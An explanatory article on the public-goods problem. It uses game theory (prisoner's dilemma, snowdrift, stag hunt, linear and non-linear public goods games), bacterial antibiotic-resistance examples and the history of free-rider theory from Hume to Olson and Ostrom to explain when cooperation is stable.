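# The public-goods problem in cooperation: free-riders, costs, benefits and stable equilibria

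## What a public good is and what makes an outcome stable

The public-goods problem is the conflict of interest that arises when an act costs the individual who performs it but benefits a whole group, including members who did nothing towards it. Economists encountered the problem in taxation and national defence, and evolutionary biologists encountered it in alarm calls, group hunting and the enzymes that microbes release. Those who do not contribute can end up better off than those who do, which makes it hard to explain why anyone keeps contributing. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, can be used to work out when individuals will contribute.

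Bacteria that resist penicillin and related drugs are a small, measurable case. Many of them make β-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys the drug and so protects neighbouring cells too. Yurtsev, Chao and colleagues (2013), in *Bacterial cheating drives the population dynamics of cooperative antibiotic resistance plasmids*, grew resistant *E. coli* together with a sensitive strain without the resistance gene. Without the burden of resistance, the sensitive cells could grow about 15% faster, and beside resistant cells they thrived in fifty times the dose that would normally stop their growth. The slower growth of the resistant cells is the cost, c, and protection from the drug is the benefit, b. A resistant cell bears the cost, so it is a cooperator. A sensitive cell is a defector, which many biologists call a "cheat". It is also a free-rider if other cells protect it. Alone in the drug, it is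 still a defector, but it has no protection and dies.

None of these words implies an intention. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, count a trait as cooperation only if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but elephants did not evolve to produce it for that reason, so it is not cooperation. They describe a two-part experiment for testing a suspected public good in bacteria. The producing strain should outgrow the non-producing one when the two are grown separately, because its cells help each other. If the strains are mixed, the non-producers should grow faster, because they share the benefit without the cost of production.

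### Public goods and other kinds of goods

Economists define a public good by two properties. It is non-excludable, meaning that no one can easily keep others from enjoying it, and non-rivalrous, meaning that one user's enjoyment leaves as much for the next. Paul Samuelson's influential definition of 1954 rested on non-rivalry. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Richard Musgrave with first combining the two properties, in 1969. Crossing them gives four kinds of goods:

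| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Others are easy to exclude** | Private good: food | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Others are hard to exclude** | Common-pool good: fish in the sea | Public good: national defence |

People can free-ride on any good they can't be excluded from using. If the good is also rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, it is a common-pool good, and people may take too much of it, as when fishing fleets empty a sea. The danger with a public good, which is non-rival, is that people contribute too little.

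A good's place in the table depends on circumstances as well as on its nature. Dionisio and Gordo (2006), in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma*, reproduce a textbook example of a road that can fall in any of the four cells. Without a toll, the road is a public good when empty and a common-pool good when jammed; with a toll, it is a club good when empty and a private good when jammed. Tolls and traffic vary by degree, so there is a continuous range between these cases. Elinor Ostrom, whose fieldwork on fisheries, forests and groundwater helped to establish common-pool resources as a separate class, treated both properties as running from low to high. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) also preferred to describe how much one person's use leaves for others, rather than rivalry.

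Most of what biologists call public goods lies within this range. An alarm call is close to the pure case, since every animal within earshot hears it and no listener uses it up. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, point out that the enzymes bacteria produce are generally common goods, though they are usually called public goods. Lerch, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *How public can public goods be?*, distinguish "public services", such as detoxification, which users do not use up, from "public consumables", such as iron-scavenging siderophores. A free-rider that takes up a siderophore with its iron leaves less for the cell that made it.

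Exclusion is a matter of degree too. A molecule that a cell makes and uses in a sealed inner compartment is private, an enzyme secreted into a well-shaken culture is fully public, and one that works in the cell wall falls between them. According to Randall and Griffin (2026) in *How social is social resistance?*, β-lactamase ranges widely along this scale. They treat the removal of the drug from the surroundings, rather than the enzyme, as the public good, because an enzyme that never leaves its cell can still lower the drug's concentration outside.

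### Payoffs, dominance and Nash equilibrium

A payoff is what a party gains or loses from an outcome, measured on a single scale such as money, satisfaction or number of offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the problem with two people, Bob and Sally, and a radio station that costs 150 to set up. Each values the station at 100, and neither can stop the other from listening. If both contribute, they split the cost and each gains 25. If only one contributes, that person pays the full cost and has a payoff of −50, while the other gains 100. In each cell, Bob's payoff comes first.

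| | Sally contributes | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob contributes** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Bob does not** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Bob's gain from switching is the change in his payoff if he moves from defection to cooperation while Sally's choice stays fixed. Switching lowers his payoff from 0 to −50 if Sally does not contribute, and from 100 to 25 if she does. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning it gives him a higher payoff whatever the other person does. The same holds for Sally, so both defect, the station never opens, and both get nothing.

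That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided that players may also randomise among their options. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest checking whether anyone would want to reconsider if all players announced their choices at once. Bob and Sally would not reconsider mutual defection, but under mutual cooperation each could gain 75 by pulling out alone.

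An equilibrium is not always a good outcome. Mutual defection here is *Pareto inefficient*, which means that some other outcome would leave at least one party better off and no one worse off. Mutual cooperation would leave both better off. Archetti and Scheuring define a social dilemma as a game with at least one Pareto-inefficient equilibrium.

Games structured like Bob and Sally's are called prisoner's dilemmas. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the first one at the RAND Corporation in January 1950, as an experiment to show that Nash's equilibrium would not always predict behaviour. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Holt and Roth report that players in that experiment and in many since have often cooperated to some extent. The equilibrium still helps explain why this cooperation is fragile.

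### Stability in a population

Bacteria do not deliberate, so biologists ask which types spread. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, applied game theory to fights between animals. Their central idea is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define as a strategy such that, if the whole population adopts it, no mutant can do better. The requirement is somewhat stricter than Nash's because it rules out an alternative that does equally well against the common strategy and better than the common strategy in meetings with its own kind. A Nash equilibrium may allow such an alternative, which could then spread.

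To follow the change itself, let x be the fraction of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random. Let W_C and W_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Under the replicator dynamics, each type spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average, which is xW_C + (1−x)W_D. The advantage of cooperators over that average works out as (1−x)(W_C − W_D), and multiplying by their share x gives

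dx/dt = x(1−x)(W_C − W_D).

The left side is the rate at which the fraction of cooperators changes. Its sign depends only on which type has the higher payoff. For a given difference in payoff, the factor x(1−x) makes change fastest when the two types are equally common and stops it when one is absent, because a missing type has no members to copy.

The resting points can be seen on a graph with x on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, payoff on the vertical axis, and one line each for W_C and W_D. Where the lines cross, the two types do equally well and x does not change. A crossing is stable if the cooperators' line is higher just to its left and lower just to its right. Cooperators then increase when they are too few and decrease when they are too many, so the population returns after a small disturbance. If the order is reversed, any small disturbance grows. The two edges are also resting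 points. All-defection is stable if the defectors' line is higher at the left edge, and all-cooperation is stable if the cooperators' line is higher at the right edge.

### Prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and stag hunt

If a whole population plays Bob and Sally's game in random pairs, the cooperators' payoff line rises from −50 at the left edge to 25 at the right, and the defectors' line rises from 0 to 100. Defectors do better at every mixture, so cooperation dies out from any starting point short of 100%. A population that began with nearly everyone earning 25 ends with everyone earning 0, because selection depends only on the difference between the two types' payoffs.

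Now raise the value of the station to 200 for each person and leave the cost at 150. A lone contributor makes a profit of 50, and two contributors make 125 each. The payoffs to the person choosing the row are now:

| Snowdrift game | Partner contributes | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 125 | 50 |
| **Do not** | 200 | 0 |

In the snowdrift game, each player's best reply is to do the opposite of their partner. The name comes from two drivers whose road is blocked by snow that either could shovel. The game is also called chicken, or hawk–dove in the study of animal fights, and the versions differ slightly in how they treat the cost when both cooperate. As the share of cooperators, x, rises from 0 to 1, the cooperators' payoff line runs from 50 to 125 and the defectors' from 0 to 200, so the lines cross at x = 0.4. Cooperators do better below that point and defectors do better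 above it, so the population settles into a stable mixed equilibrium with 40% cooperators. Yurtsev and colleagues liken the coexistence of their bacteria to this game, but warn that the resistant share overshot its equilibrium before settling there, which the simple model does not allow.

When cooperators and defectors coexist with 40% cooperating, everyone earns 80 on average, against 125 if all contributed, because in 36% of pairs nobody pays. Philosophers and biologists differ on what the subject includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* counts chicken as a collective action problem but not as a free-rider problem, on the ground that each agent's incentive not to contribute does not endanger efficient production in that game. That is reasonable for two people who can settle which of them will pay, since a station with a single contributor wastes nothing.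 But strangers who meet at random have no way to settle it, and many of the defectors among them benefit from other people's contributions.

In the third pattern, the value is back to 100, but the station needs both people's work, worth 75 each. If only one person works, that work is wasted.

| Stag hunt | Partner contributes | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 25 | −75 |
| **Do not** | 0 | 0 |

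In the stag hunt, which social scientists also call the assurance game, each player's best reply is to do the same as their partner. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's about hunters. Defectors receive a payoff of 0 whatever the fraction of cooperators, x, while the cooperators' payoff rises from −75 to 25 as x increases from 0 to 1. The two payoffs are equal at x = 0.75, but this equilibrium is unstable. Cooperation takes over if the starting fraction is above 0.75 and disappears if it is below, so the game has two stable outcomes, which is called bistability. The game also shows that a Nash equilibrium need not be evolutionarily stable. Two players who each contribute with probability 0.75 are at a Nash equilibrium, but a population at that mixture would not stay there.

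All three patterns follow from two numbers, the gain from switching to cooperation when the partner defects (g₀) and the gain when the partner cooperates (g₁). If both are negative, defection takes over. If g₀ is positive and g₁ negative, the types coexist, and if the signs are reversed, there are two stable outcomes. In the last two cases the lines cross at x = g₀/(g₀ − g₁), which for the snowdrift numbers is 50/(50 + 75) = 0.4. Archetti and Scheuring obtain the same division from one general payoff table, together with a fourth case in which both gains are positive and cooperation spreads without conflict. They complain that most research on cooperation has treated the prisoner's dilemma as the only social dilemma. The practical problem is to escape universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma, to raise the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game, and to get from the bad stable outcome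 to the good one in the stag hunt.

### People who choose and genes that do not

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceived game theory as a way of analysing human conflicts, and Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalled that its usefulness for animals was at first sight unexpected. It applies to animals because it requires only payoffs and some process by which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. In economics, payoffs are usually money and players are assumed to choose rationally. Dionisio and Gordo contrast this with biology, where payoffs are changes in fitness, meaning reproductive success, and strategies are hereditary. A mixed equilibrium can therefore describe a person who contributes four times in ten, or a population in which four individuals in ten always contribute. Social learning, in which people copy whoever is doing well, falls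 between rational choice and inheritance. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) treats it alongside inheritance as a way for successful strategies to spread.

The readings differ over whether reasons and expectations can change behavior. A person can act on a forecast, reach an agreement or try something that nobody in the group has yet done, whereas natural selection works only on differences in reproduction among types that already exist. In the stag hunt, two people stuck at mutual defection can talk, see that each would gain 25, and move together to mutual cooperation, where neither has a reason to back out. In a population of defectors playing the same game in random pairs, a few mutant cooperators would meet mostly defectors, lose 75 nearly every time and die out. The replicator dynamics would not raise their share to the 75% above which cooperation does better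 than defection.

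## Why free-riders gain when benefits are shared equally

The standard model of cooperation in larger groups is the linear public goods game. Each of N members chooses whether to pay a cost c into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by r and divides the result equally among all N members, including those who paid nothing. "Linear" means that each contribution adds the same amount, however many other members contribute.

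If i members contribute, the payoffs are

defector: rci/N

cooperator: rci/N − c.

A contribution of c produces rc. The contributor gets back only rc/N, and the other members receive the remaining rc(N−1)/N. In a group of five with c = 1 and r = 3, a contribution produces 3, of which 0.6 returns to the contributor and 2.4 goes to the other four. The contributor has a net loss of 0.4, while the group as a whole has a net gain of 2.

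| Contributors among the other four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to a defector** | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| **Payoff to a cooperator** | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2 |

If all five cooperate, each gets 2. If one defects, that member gets 2.4 and the other four get 1.4 each. If only one cooperates, that member loses 0.4 and the four defectors get 0.6 each. A member always gets 0.4 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do.

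The lone defector finishes 1 ahead of each of the other four players. Only 0.4 of that lead is the defector's own gain, and the other 0.6 is what each of the others lost when the pot shrank. *Public goods games* (Hauert, 2005) shows that the game is equivalent to a set of prisoner's dilemmas, one with each other member. With these numbers, a contributor loses a net 0.1 in each of four such games to give the partner 0.6.

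### The rule: compare r with N

A member who switches from defecting to cooperating gains rc/N − c, or c(r/N − 1), regardless of how many others contribute. This gain is negative when r is below N, so defection dominates, and positive when r is above N, so cooperation dominates. If everyone cooperates, each member gets (r − 1)c, which is more than the zero they get if everyone defects whenever r is above 1. Individual and group interests therefore conflict when r is between 1 and N.

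The same result holds for a large population whose members form groups at random. A cooperator and a defector each meet (N−1)x other cooperators on average, so their payoffs differ only by the gain from switching, and the replicator dynamics become

dx/dt = x(1−x)c(r/N − 1).

The two lines on the payoff graph are parallel, so no stable mixture exists. When r is less than N, cooperation dies out unless everyone cooperates at the start. When r is greater than N, cooperation takes over as long as someone cooperates at the start. If r equals N exactly, the lines coincide and selection favours neither type. Archetti and Scheuring know of no linear public good outside behavioural experiments. Non-linear benefits can support stable mixtures.

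Cooperation can take over even though free-riders earn more than the cooperators in their own group. If r rises to 6 in the group of five and one member defects, the defector gets 4.8 and the cooperators get 3.8 each, but the defector would get 5 by contributing. Hauert describes this case as by-product mutualism, because selfish individuals invest for their own return and the others benefit incidentally. Cooperators earn more on average across the population because a cooperator's own contribution ensures that its group has at least one contributor.

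In a small population this advantage shrinks slightly. A cooperator cannot be its own partner, so among the Z−1 individuals it might meet there is one cooperator fewer than among those a defector might meet. Its group therefore holds, on average, (N−1)/(Z−1) fewer *other* cooperators. Subtracting the lost benefit gives

W_C − W_D = (rc/N)(Z−N)/(Z−1) − c,

which is positive only if r is above N(Z−1)/(Z−N). For groups of five in a population of 100, the threshold is about 5.2 instead of 5. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, derive the same threshold for populations in which mutations are rare and payoffs have only a weak influence on who copies whom. Above it, cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run.

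At r = 5.1, then, a person who cares only about their own payoff should contribute, since each unit they contribute returns 1.02 to them. Selection in a population of 100 would still favour defectors, because each unit also gives 1.02 to each of four competitors. If the whole population plays as a single group, selection favours defectors at any value of r, because every defector earns c more than every cooperator.

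### Why the benefit reaches those who did not pay

Some benefits spread physically, as a secreted enzyme or an alarm call does. Others reach everyone because the costly act changes the surroundings rather than the individual that performs it. A cell that clears a drug from its surroundings makes them safer for every cell there, whereas thick fur warms only the animal that grows it. The economist Howard Bowen, quoted by Desmarais-Tremblay, wrote in 1948 that such goods "become part of the general environment". Likewise, a company that successfully lobbies for a tax exemption wins it for every company that fits the law's description.

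A third reason is that keeping others out can take too many resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a village that builds a fence against tigers. The fence protects every household inside it, including any that refused to collect wood. The villagers could route the fence to leave out the house of someone who refused, but the detour might take more wood than that person's share. "Non-excludable" usually means that excluding people is possible but would take too many resources.

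People also share benefits that they could easily withhold. A tax-funded health service could turn away patients who evaded their taxes, and each treatment uses up a doctor's time, so medical care is both excludable and rivalrous. But people can free-ride on the service if it treats everyone. The encyclopedia concludes that free-riding does not require a public good in the strict sense. People need only believe that they can receive the good without contributing.

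### What counts as a free-rider problem

According to the encyclopedia, a free-rider problem exists when each member's incentive not to contribute endangers the efficient production of a good by the group. Three conditions make one likely:

- Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute.
- A contribution probably costs the contributor more than it brings back to them.
- One member's decision has little effect on what the others contribute.

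The group of five with r = 3 meets all of these conditions if its members choose at the same moment. When everyone contributes 1, each member receives 3, of which 2.4 comes from the others' contributions and 0.6 from the member's own. The condition about influence matters because a threat could change the result. If the other four would stop contributing as soon as one member stopped, that member's payoff would fall from 2 to 0.

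The free-rider problem can take two forms. In non-production, nobody contributes and the good is never produced, so nobody can free-ride. In underproduction, some members contribute and others benefit without contributing. If three of the five contribute, the group's total payoff is 6 instead of 10, with 1.8 for each defector and 0.8 for each cooperator. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small subgroup may gain from providing the good even if nobody else contributes. Here two contributors are enough, since each earns 0.2. But the subgroup has its own free-rider problem, because either member would earn 0.6 by leaving the other to contribute alone.

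Chicken, also called the snowdrift game, is a harder case, which the encyclopedia excludes. In the radio station example, the station costs 150 and is worth 200 to each person, and the stable mixture has 40% cooperators. At that mixture, contributing gains a person 200 in the 60% of cases where the partner does not pay, or 120 on average. It costs 150 in those cases and 75 when the partner also pays, which also averages 120. The contribution costs the contributor exactly what it brings back, so it does not meet the condition that it cost more. Production is still inefficient, since many pairs have no station.

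According to the encyclopedia itself, defection need not dominate in a free-rider problem. Its example is a police service funded by millions of people. Any one of them may prefer not to pay, but if there were no police, the same person might gladly join a neighbourhood patrol. In chicken, too, the best choice depends on how many others contribute. Efficiency is therefore the only reason for the exclusion. For strangers paired at random, the biologists' usage is better.

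The tragedy of the commons is the reverse case, a free-rider problem in which there may be no free-riders. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's example, herders share a pasture. The owner of an extra cow gets all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. A herder contributes by keeping a cow off the land. Suppose this costs the herder 1 and saves grass worth a total of 3 to a group of five. The herder gets back 0.6, as in the linear game. If nobody holds back, there are no contributions to free-ride on, but the herders still lose the pasture. However, the grass is a common-pool good, so a neighbour's extra cow may eat whatever one herder saves.

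Whether a situation is a free-rider problem can also depend on who the group's members are. According to the encyclopedia, climate change is a free-rider problem for nations that last for centuries, since all of them would be better off if all cut their emissions, but not for the individuals alive at one time. Much of the harm from emissions by people who are now old and rich will fall on younger and future poor people, so the old and rich would not themselves have been better off if everyone had cut back.

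### From Hume's meadow to Hardin's pasture

In *Of Morals*, the third book of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume described two neighbours who want to drain a meadow they own in common. They can easily agree to do it, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people could not manage it, because they would struggle to coordinate a complicated plan and each would look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". The two neighbours are closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma, since neither can enjoy a drained meadow if he withdraws. Hume's comparison therefore changes the structure of the game as well as the number of players. His remedy was government. According to UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, he credited magistrates with building the bridges, opening the harbours and equipping the fleets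 that individuals would leave to one another.

Some later economists modelled taxes as voluntary payments for public services. The Italian Antonio De Viti de Marco dismissed those who took the services without wanting to pay as a "pathological group". In a long footnote in 1939, Richard Musgrave asked what would happen if everyone behaved that way. He argued that one contributor among many could pay less without noticeably affecting the service or provoking reprisals, but that if all did so, the service would shrink. Desmarais-Tremblay identifies this footnote as the first clear statement of the free-riding argument in English. Musgrave thought it as unrealistic to assume pure selfishness as to assume pure altruism.

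Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper set out how much of a public good a society should produce. He later described it as a mathematical exposition of a theory that went back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. Everyone consumes the same unit of a public good, so its value to society is the sum of its values to each person. Producing another unit is efficient as long as this sum exceeds its cost. In the linear game, a contribution of 1 is worth r to the group, so it is efficient whenever r is above 1. But the contributor compares the cost with r/N, their own share of the benefit. Musgrave stressed that, in practice, the sum cannot be found through a market, because people who know they can't be excluded have no need to reveal what the good is worth to them.

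James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) extended the argument from taxation to groups of every kind. Olson held that self-interested people would not organise to pursue a common interest unless their group was quite small, or unless coercion or some special device, such as cheaper insurance for trade union members, gave them a separate reason to do so. Many political thinkers had assumed that a common interest was enough. According to Ostrom, Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

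Garrett Hardin's article on the commons followed in 1968 and made the example of the herders famous. Olson and Hardin described their dilemmas in words. The many-player prisoner's dilemma, which gives the linear game its structure, appeared only in the early 1970s, about twenty years after the two-player version.

### Do larger groups do worse?

Olson also claimed that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a public good and are less likely to obtain any at all. The linear game, again with cost c = 1, supports this if r stays the same as the group grows, but the result is more complicated if the marginal return, r/N, stays the same.

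| Members | Gain from switching, with r = 3 | Gain from switching, with r/N = 0.6 | Payoff to each if all cooperate, with r/N = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 20 | −0.85 | −0.4 | 11 |
| 100 | −0.97 | −0.4 | 59 |

With r fixed at 3, contributing brings a net gain in a group of two, breaks even in a group of three and brings a growing net loss in larger groups. Cooperators also disappear faster from a population that plays in larger groups. With the marginal return fixed at 0.6, the incentive to defect is the same in every group, but the loss when everyone defects rises from 0.2 to 59 per member as the group grows. Larger groups therefore fall further short of what they could achieve, as Olson said.

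Which of these assumptions fits depends on rivalry, or whether one member's use of the good leaves less for the others. A fixed r suits goods such as money or food, because each member's share shrinks as the group grows. If newcomers can benefit without taking anything from the rest, as with a radio signal, a fixed marginal return fits better. Samuelson's definition of a public good implies a fixed marginal return, so Olson's argument that incentives weaken as groups grow is least secure for pure public goods.

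In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) made this criticism in terms of cost. They imagine a university department in which anyone may use any computer terminal, so a larger department needs more terminals. They calculate that a terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in a department of ten and a hundredth in a department of 100. At $500, a terminal is worth buying only if the buyer values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one. Olson is right about this case, but not about a campaign for a new law. The campaign costs its supporters about the same however many other people benefit, so each supporter's reasons for paying do not weaken as that number grows.

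Olson conceded in a footnote that most of the goods he discussed were largely of this kind. In another, he restated his claim as an empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want generally cost more than any one member's small share of the benefit. Oliver and Marwell reply that the claim about size is wrong, unless a "large" group is defined as one in which no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, in which case the claim is true by definition.

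They add that a larger group can be more likely to get the good if its members differ in their willingness and ability to pay. Suppose one computer user in a hundred is willing and able to pay the whole fee for connecting a site to an international network. The chance that a site with N users has at least one such user is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 10% for ten users, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" and expected such groups to be small.

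Oliver and Marwell also cite studies of the 1960s in which the size of a city's Black population was the best predictor of riots, and the size of the student body was the best predictor of campus protests. These findings count against the idea that large groups do not act. They are weaker evidence about individual incentives, because a university with twenty times as many students could have more protests even if each student were less willing to join one. Similarly, when a power cut affects more people, the electricity company usually gets more calls, though the share of customers who call may be smaller.

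Group size can also matter in ways that r/N leaves out. Hume's thousand neighbours would struggle to agree on a plan even if all of them were willing to work, and people in a large group find it harder to notice who has not contributed. A large group may therefore do worse than a small one even when both have the same marginal return.

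## When each extra contribution adds less or more than the last

In the linear game, a contribution brings its maker rc/N whether or not anyone else contributes. Many benefits do not work like that. One lookout may spot most approaching predators and a fifth hardly any more, whereas a lone hunter may achieve nothing against prey that five hunters can bring down. To allow for this, let d(j) be the benefit that an individual gets from its own contribution when j others in its group contribute. Its gain from switching to cooperation is then

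d(j) − c.

In a group of N, the number of other contributors, j, runs from 0 to N−1, so each game has N gains, d(0) to d(N−1). Returns are *diminishing* if d(j) falls as j rises, and *increasing* if d(j) rises with j.

### Which type can spread when rare

Motro (1991), in *Co-operation and defection*, analysed both cases with a constant cost. With diminishing returns, there can be one mixed equilibrium, which is stable. With increasing returns, there can also be one, but it is unstable and separates two stable outcomes, all-defection and all-cooperation.

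The case where one type is very rare shows why. A single cooperator in a population of defectors has only defectors in its group, so its contribution brings it d(0), and it can spread if d(0) is above c. A single defector in a population of cooperators has N−1 contributing partners. By not contributing, it saves c and gives up d(N−1), so it can spread if d(N−1) is below c.

With diminishing returns, d(0) is the largest benefit on the list and d(N−1) the smallest. If the cost lies between them, each type spreads when rare, and the population settles at a mixture. This is the many-player version of the snowdrift game. With increasing returns, the order reverses. If the cost lies between the two values, neither type can spread when rare, and whichever is common enough at the start takes over. This is the many-player version of the stag hunt.

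There is only one mixed equilibrium because the average value of a contribution moves in one direction as the fraction of cooperators, x, rises. Random groups then contain more other contributors, so with diminishing returns an individual's own contribution brings them less on average, and this average can equal the cost at only one value of x. If the cost is higher than every d(j), defection takes over whatever the shape of the returns, and if it is lower than every d(j), cooperation does.

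Motro also asked whether recognisable defectors could invade a population whose members each contribute with some probability. They always can in some versions of the game, but in others the population can resist them. When returns diminish, being recognised can help a defector, because partners who know that someone will not contribute have more reason to contribute themselves.

### A model with a constant ratio

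In *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) put these ideas into a simple model in which each further contribution is worth ω times the last. They call the effect "discounting" when ω is below 1 and "synergy" when it is above 1. Economists often use "discounting" for the lower value of future benefits, but time plays no part here, according to EvoLudo, Hauert's website of simulations.

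The first contribution gives every member rc/N, the second gives every member ωrc/N, and so on. If i members contribute, each member receives

(rc/N)(1 + ω + ω^2 + … + ω^(i−1)).

A contributor with j contributing partners therefore gets d(j) = (rc/N)ω^j from its own contribution. Setting ω to 1 gives the linear game.

To find the mixed equilibrium, take the average of d(j) over random groups. Each of the N−1 partners is a cooperator with probability x, in which case it multiplies the value of the contribution by ω. Otherwise it leaves the value unchanged. On average, then, each partner multiplies the value by 1 − x + ωx, or 1 − (1−ω)x. Since the partners are independent of one another, the difference between the two types' average payoffs is

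W_C − W_D = c{(r/N)[1 − (1−ω)x]^(N−1) − 1}.

The types do equally well when this is zero, so that 1 − (1−ω)x = (N/r)^(1/(N−1)). Solving for x gives

x* = (1 − (N/r)^(1/(N−1)))/(1 − ω).

This value lies between 0 and 1 only if the cost lies between what the first contribution and the last one bring their makers. That gives four regimes:

| First contribution brings its maker | Last contribution brings its maker | Outcome | Range of r for N = 5, ω = 0.5 | Range of r for N = 5, ω = 1.5 |
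|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than c | Less than c | Defection takes over | Below 5 | Below 0.99 |
| More than c | Less than c | Stable mixture at x* | 5 to 80 | None |
| Less than c | More than c | Two stable outcomes, with a tipping point at x* | None | 0.99 to 5 |
| More than c | More than c | Cooperation takes over | Above 80 | Above 5 |

For a group of five with a cost of 1, the gains from switching in two examples are:

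| Other contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ω = 0.5, r = 10** | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.875 |
| **ω = 1.5, r = 2** | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.35 | +1.025 |

With ω = 0.5 and r = 10, the population settles at 32% cooperators. Players earn 2 on average, compared with 2.875 if everyone contributed. About 15% of groups have no contributors and get nothing.

A group of five does best here with four contributors, because the fifth contribution costs 1 but adds only 0.625 in total, or 0.125 for each member. In the two-player snowdrift game, by contrast, the pair does best when both cooperate. Archetti and Scheuring criticise biologists who gave up on game theory because their yeast grew best when some cells were defectors. That finding conflicts with the two-player game but fits a many-player game with diminishing returns.

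The mixture is sensitive to the cost. If the benefits stay the same and the cost halves to 0.5, r doubles to 20 and the share of cooperators rises to 59%. If the cost doubles to 2, r falls to 5 and cooperation dies out, although everyone would earn 1.875 if all contributed. At that cost, a lone contributor just breaks even, and anyone with at least one contributing partner loses by contributing.

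With ω = 1.5 and r = 2, the tipping point is at 51%. Cooperation spreads until everyone earns 4.275 if the starting fraction of contributors is higher, and disappears if it is lower. A member gains by contributing only if at least three of the other four contribute. At the tipping point, an average of only about two do, but the large gains in groups with many contributors make up for the small losses in the rest. Raising r to 4 would lower the tipping point to 11%.

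Diminishing returns also change the effect of group size. In the linear game, members of large and small groups have the same incentive to defect if the marginal return, r/N, is the same. Suppose the first contribution again brings each member 2, whatever the group size, with ω = 0.5 and a cost of 1. The stable share of cooperators is 32% in groups of five, 7% in groups of 20 and 1.4% in groups of 100. The average number of contributors per group hardly changes, at 1.6, 1.4 and 1.4. Everyone earns 2 on average in each case, but a group of five could earn 2.95 per member with four contributors, the best number for that size, and a group of 100 could earn 3.90 with eight. The larger group therefore falls further short of what it could achieve, as Olson claimed.

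### Finding equilibria from the signs of the gains

The ω model is unusually easy to solve. In general, the average gain from switching is a polynomial in x of degree up to N−1, and polynomials of degree five or more have no general algebraic solution. Researchers studying groups of more than five therefore often relied on long, special calculations or on computers. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, showed that the signs of the gains often provide the answer.

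The method is to write out the gains in order, from no other contributors to N−1, ignore any zeros, and count how often the sign changes. Two rules then apply:

- All-defection is stable if the first gain is negative, and all-cooperation is stable if the last gain is positive.
- The number of mixed equilibria is equal to the number of sign changes, or smaller by an even number. An equilibrium where the average gain touches zero without crossing it counts at least twice.

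The rules work because the average gain in the population is a weighted average of the gains on the list. The weights are the probabilities of having 0, 1, 2 and so on contributing partners, and higher numbers become more likely as x rises. Mathematicians call such an average a polynomial in Bernstein form. As x rises, it changes sign at most as many times as the gains do along the list.

If the gains change sign once, there is exactly one mixed equilibrium. It is stable if the gains go from positive to negative and unstable if they go the other way. Motro's result follows because gains that only fall or only rise can change sign at most once.

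The net gain from contributing can change sign twice when the benefit follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off. Suppose that in a group of five, a member's own contribution brings it 0.5, 2, 1.5, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on whether 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others contribute. If contributing costs 1, the net gains are −0.5, +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.8. The share of cooperators then has an unstable equilibrium at about 10% and a stable one at about 62%, so cooperation dies out if it starts below the unstable equilibrium and settles at the stable one if it starts above.

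With a cost of 1.5, the gains are −1, +0.5, 0, −1 and −1.3. The sign still changes twice, but there is no mixed equilibrium. A member gains by contributing only when exactly one other member contributes, and such groups are never common enough to offset the losses in the others. With two sign changes, whether a mixed equilibrium exists therefore depends on whether the average gain rises above zero at any value of x, which in this example requires a cost below about 1.39. Benefits that appear all at once when enough members contribute are an extreme case of the S-shaped curve.

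Hauert and colleagues stated that games in which the value of further contributions changes at different rates for cooperators and defectors could have up to N−1 mixed equilibria. Peña and colleagues later used their method to show that these games never have more than two, however large the group, because the list of gains changes sign at most twice.

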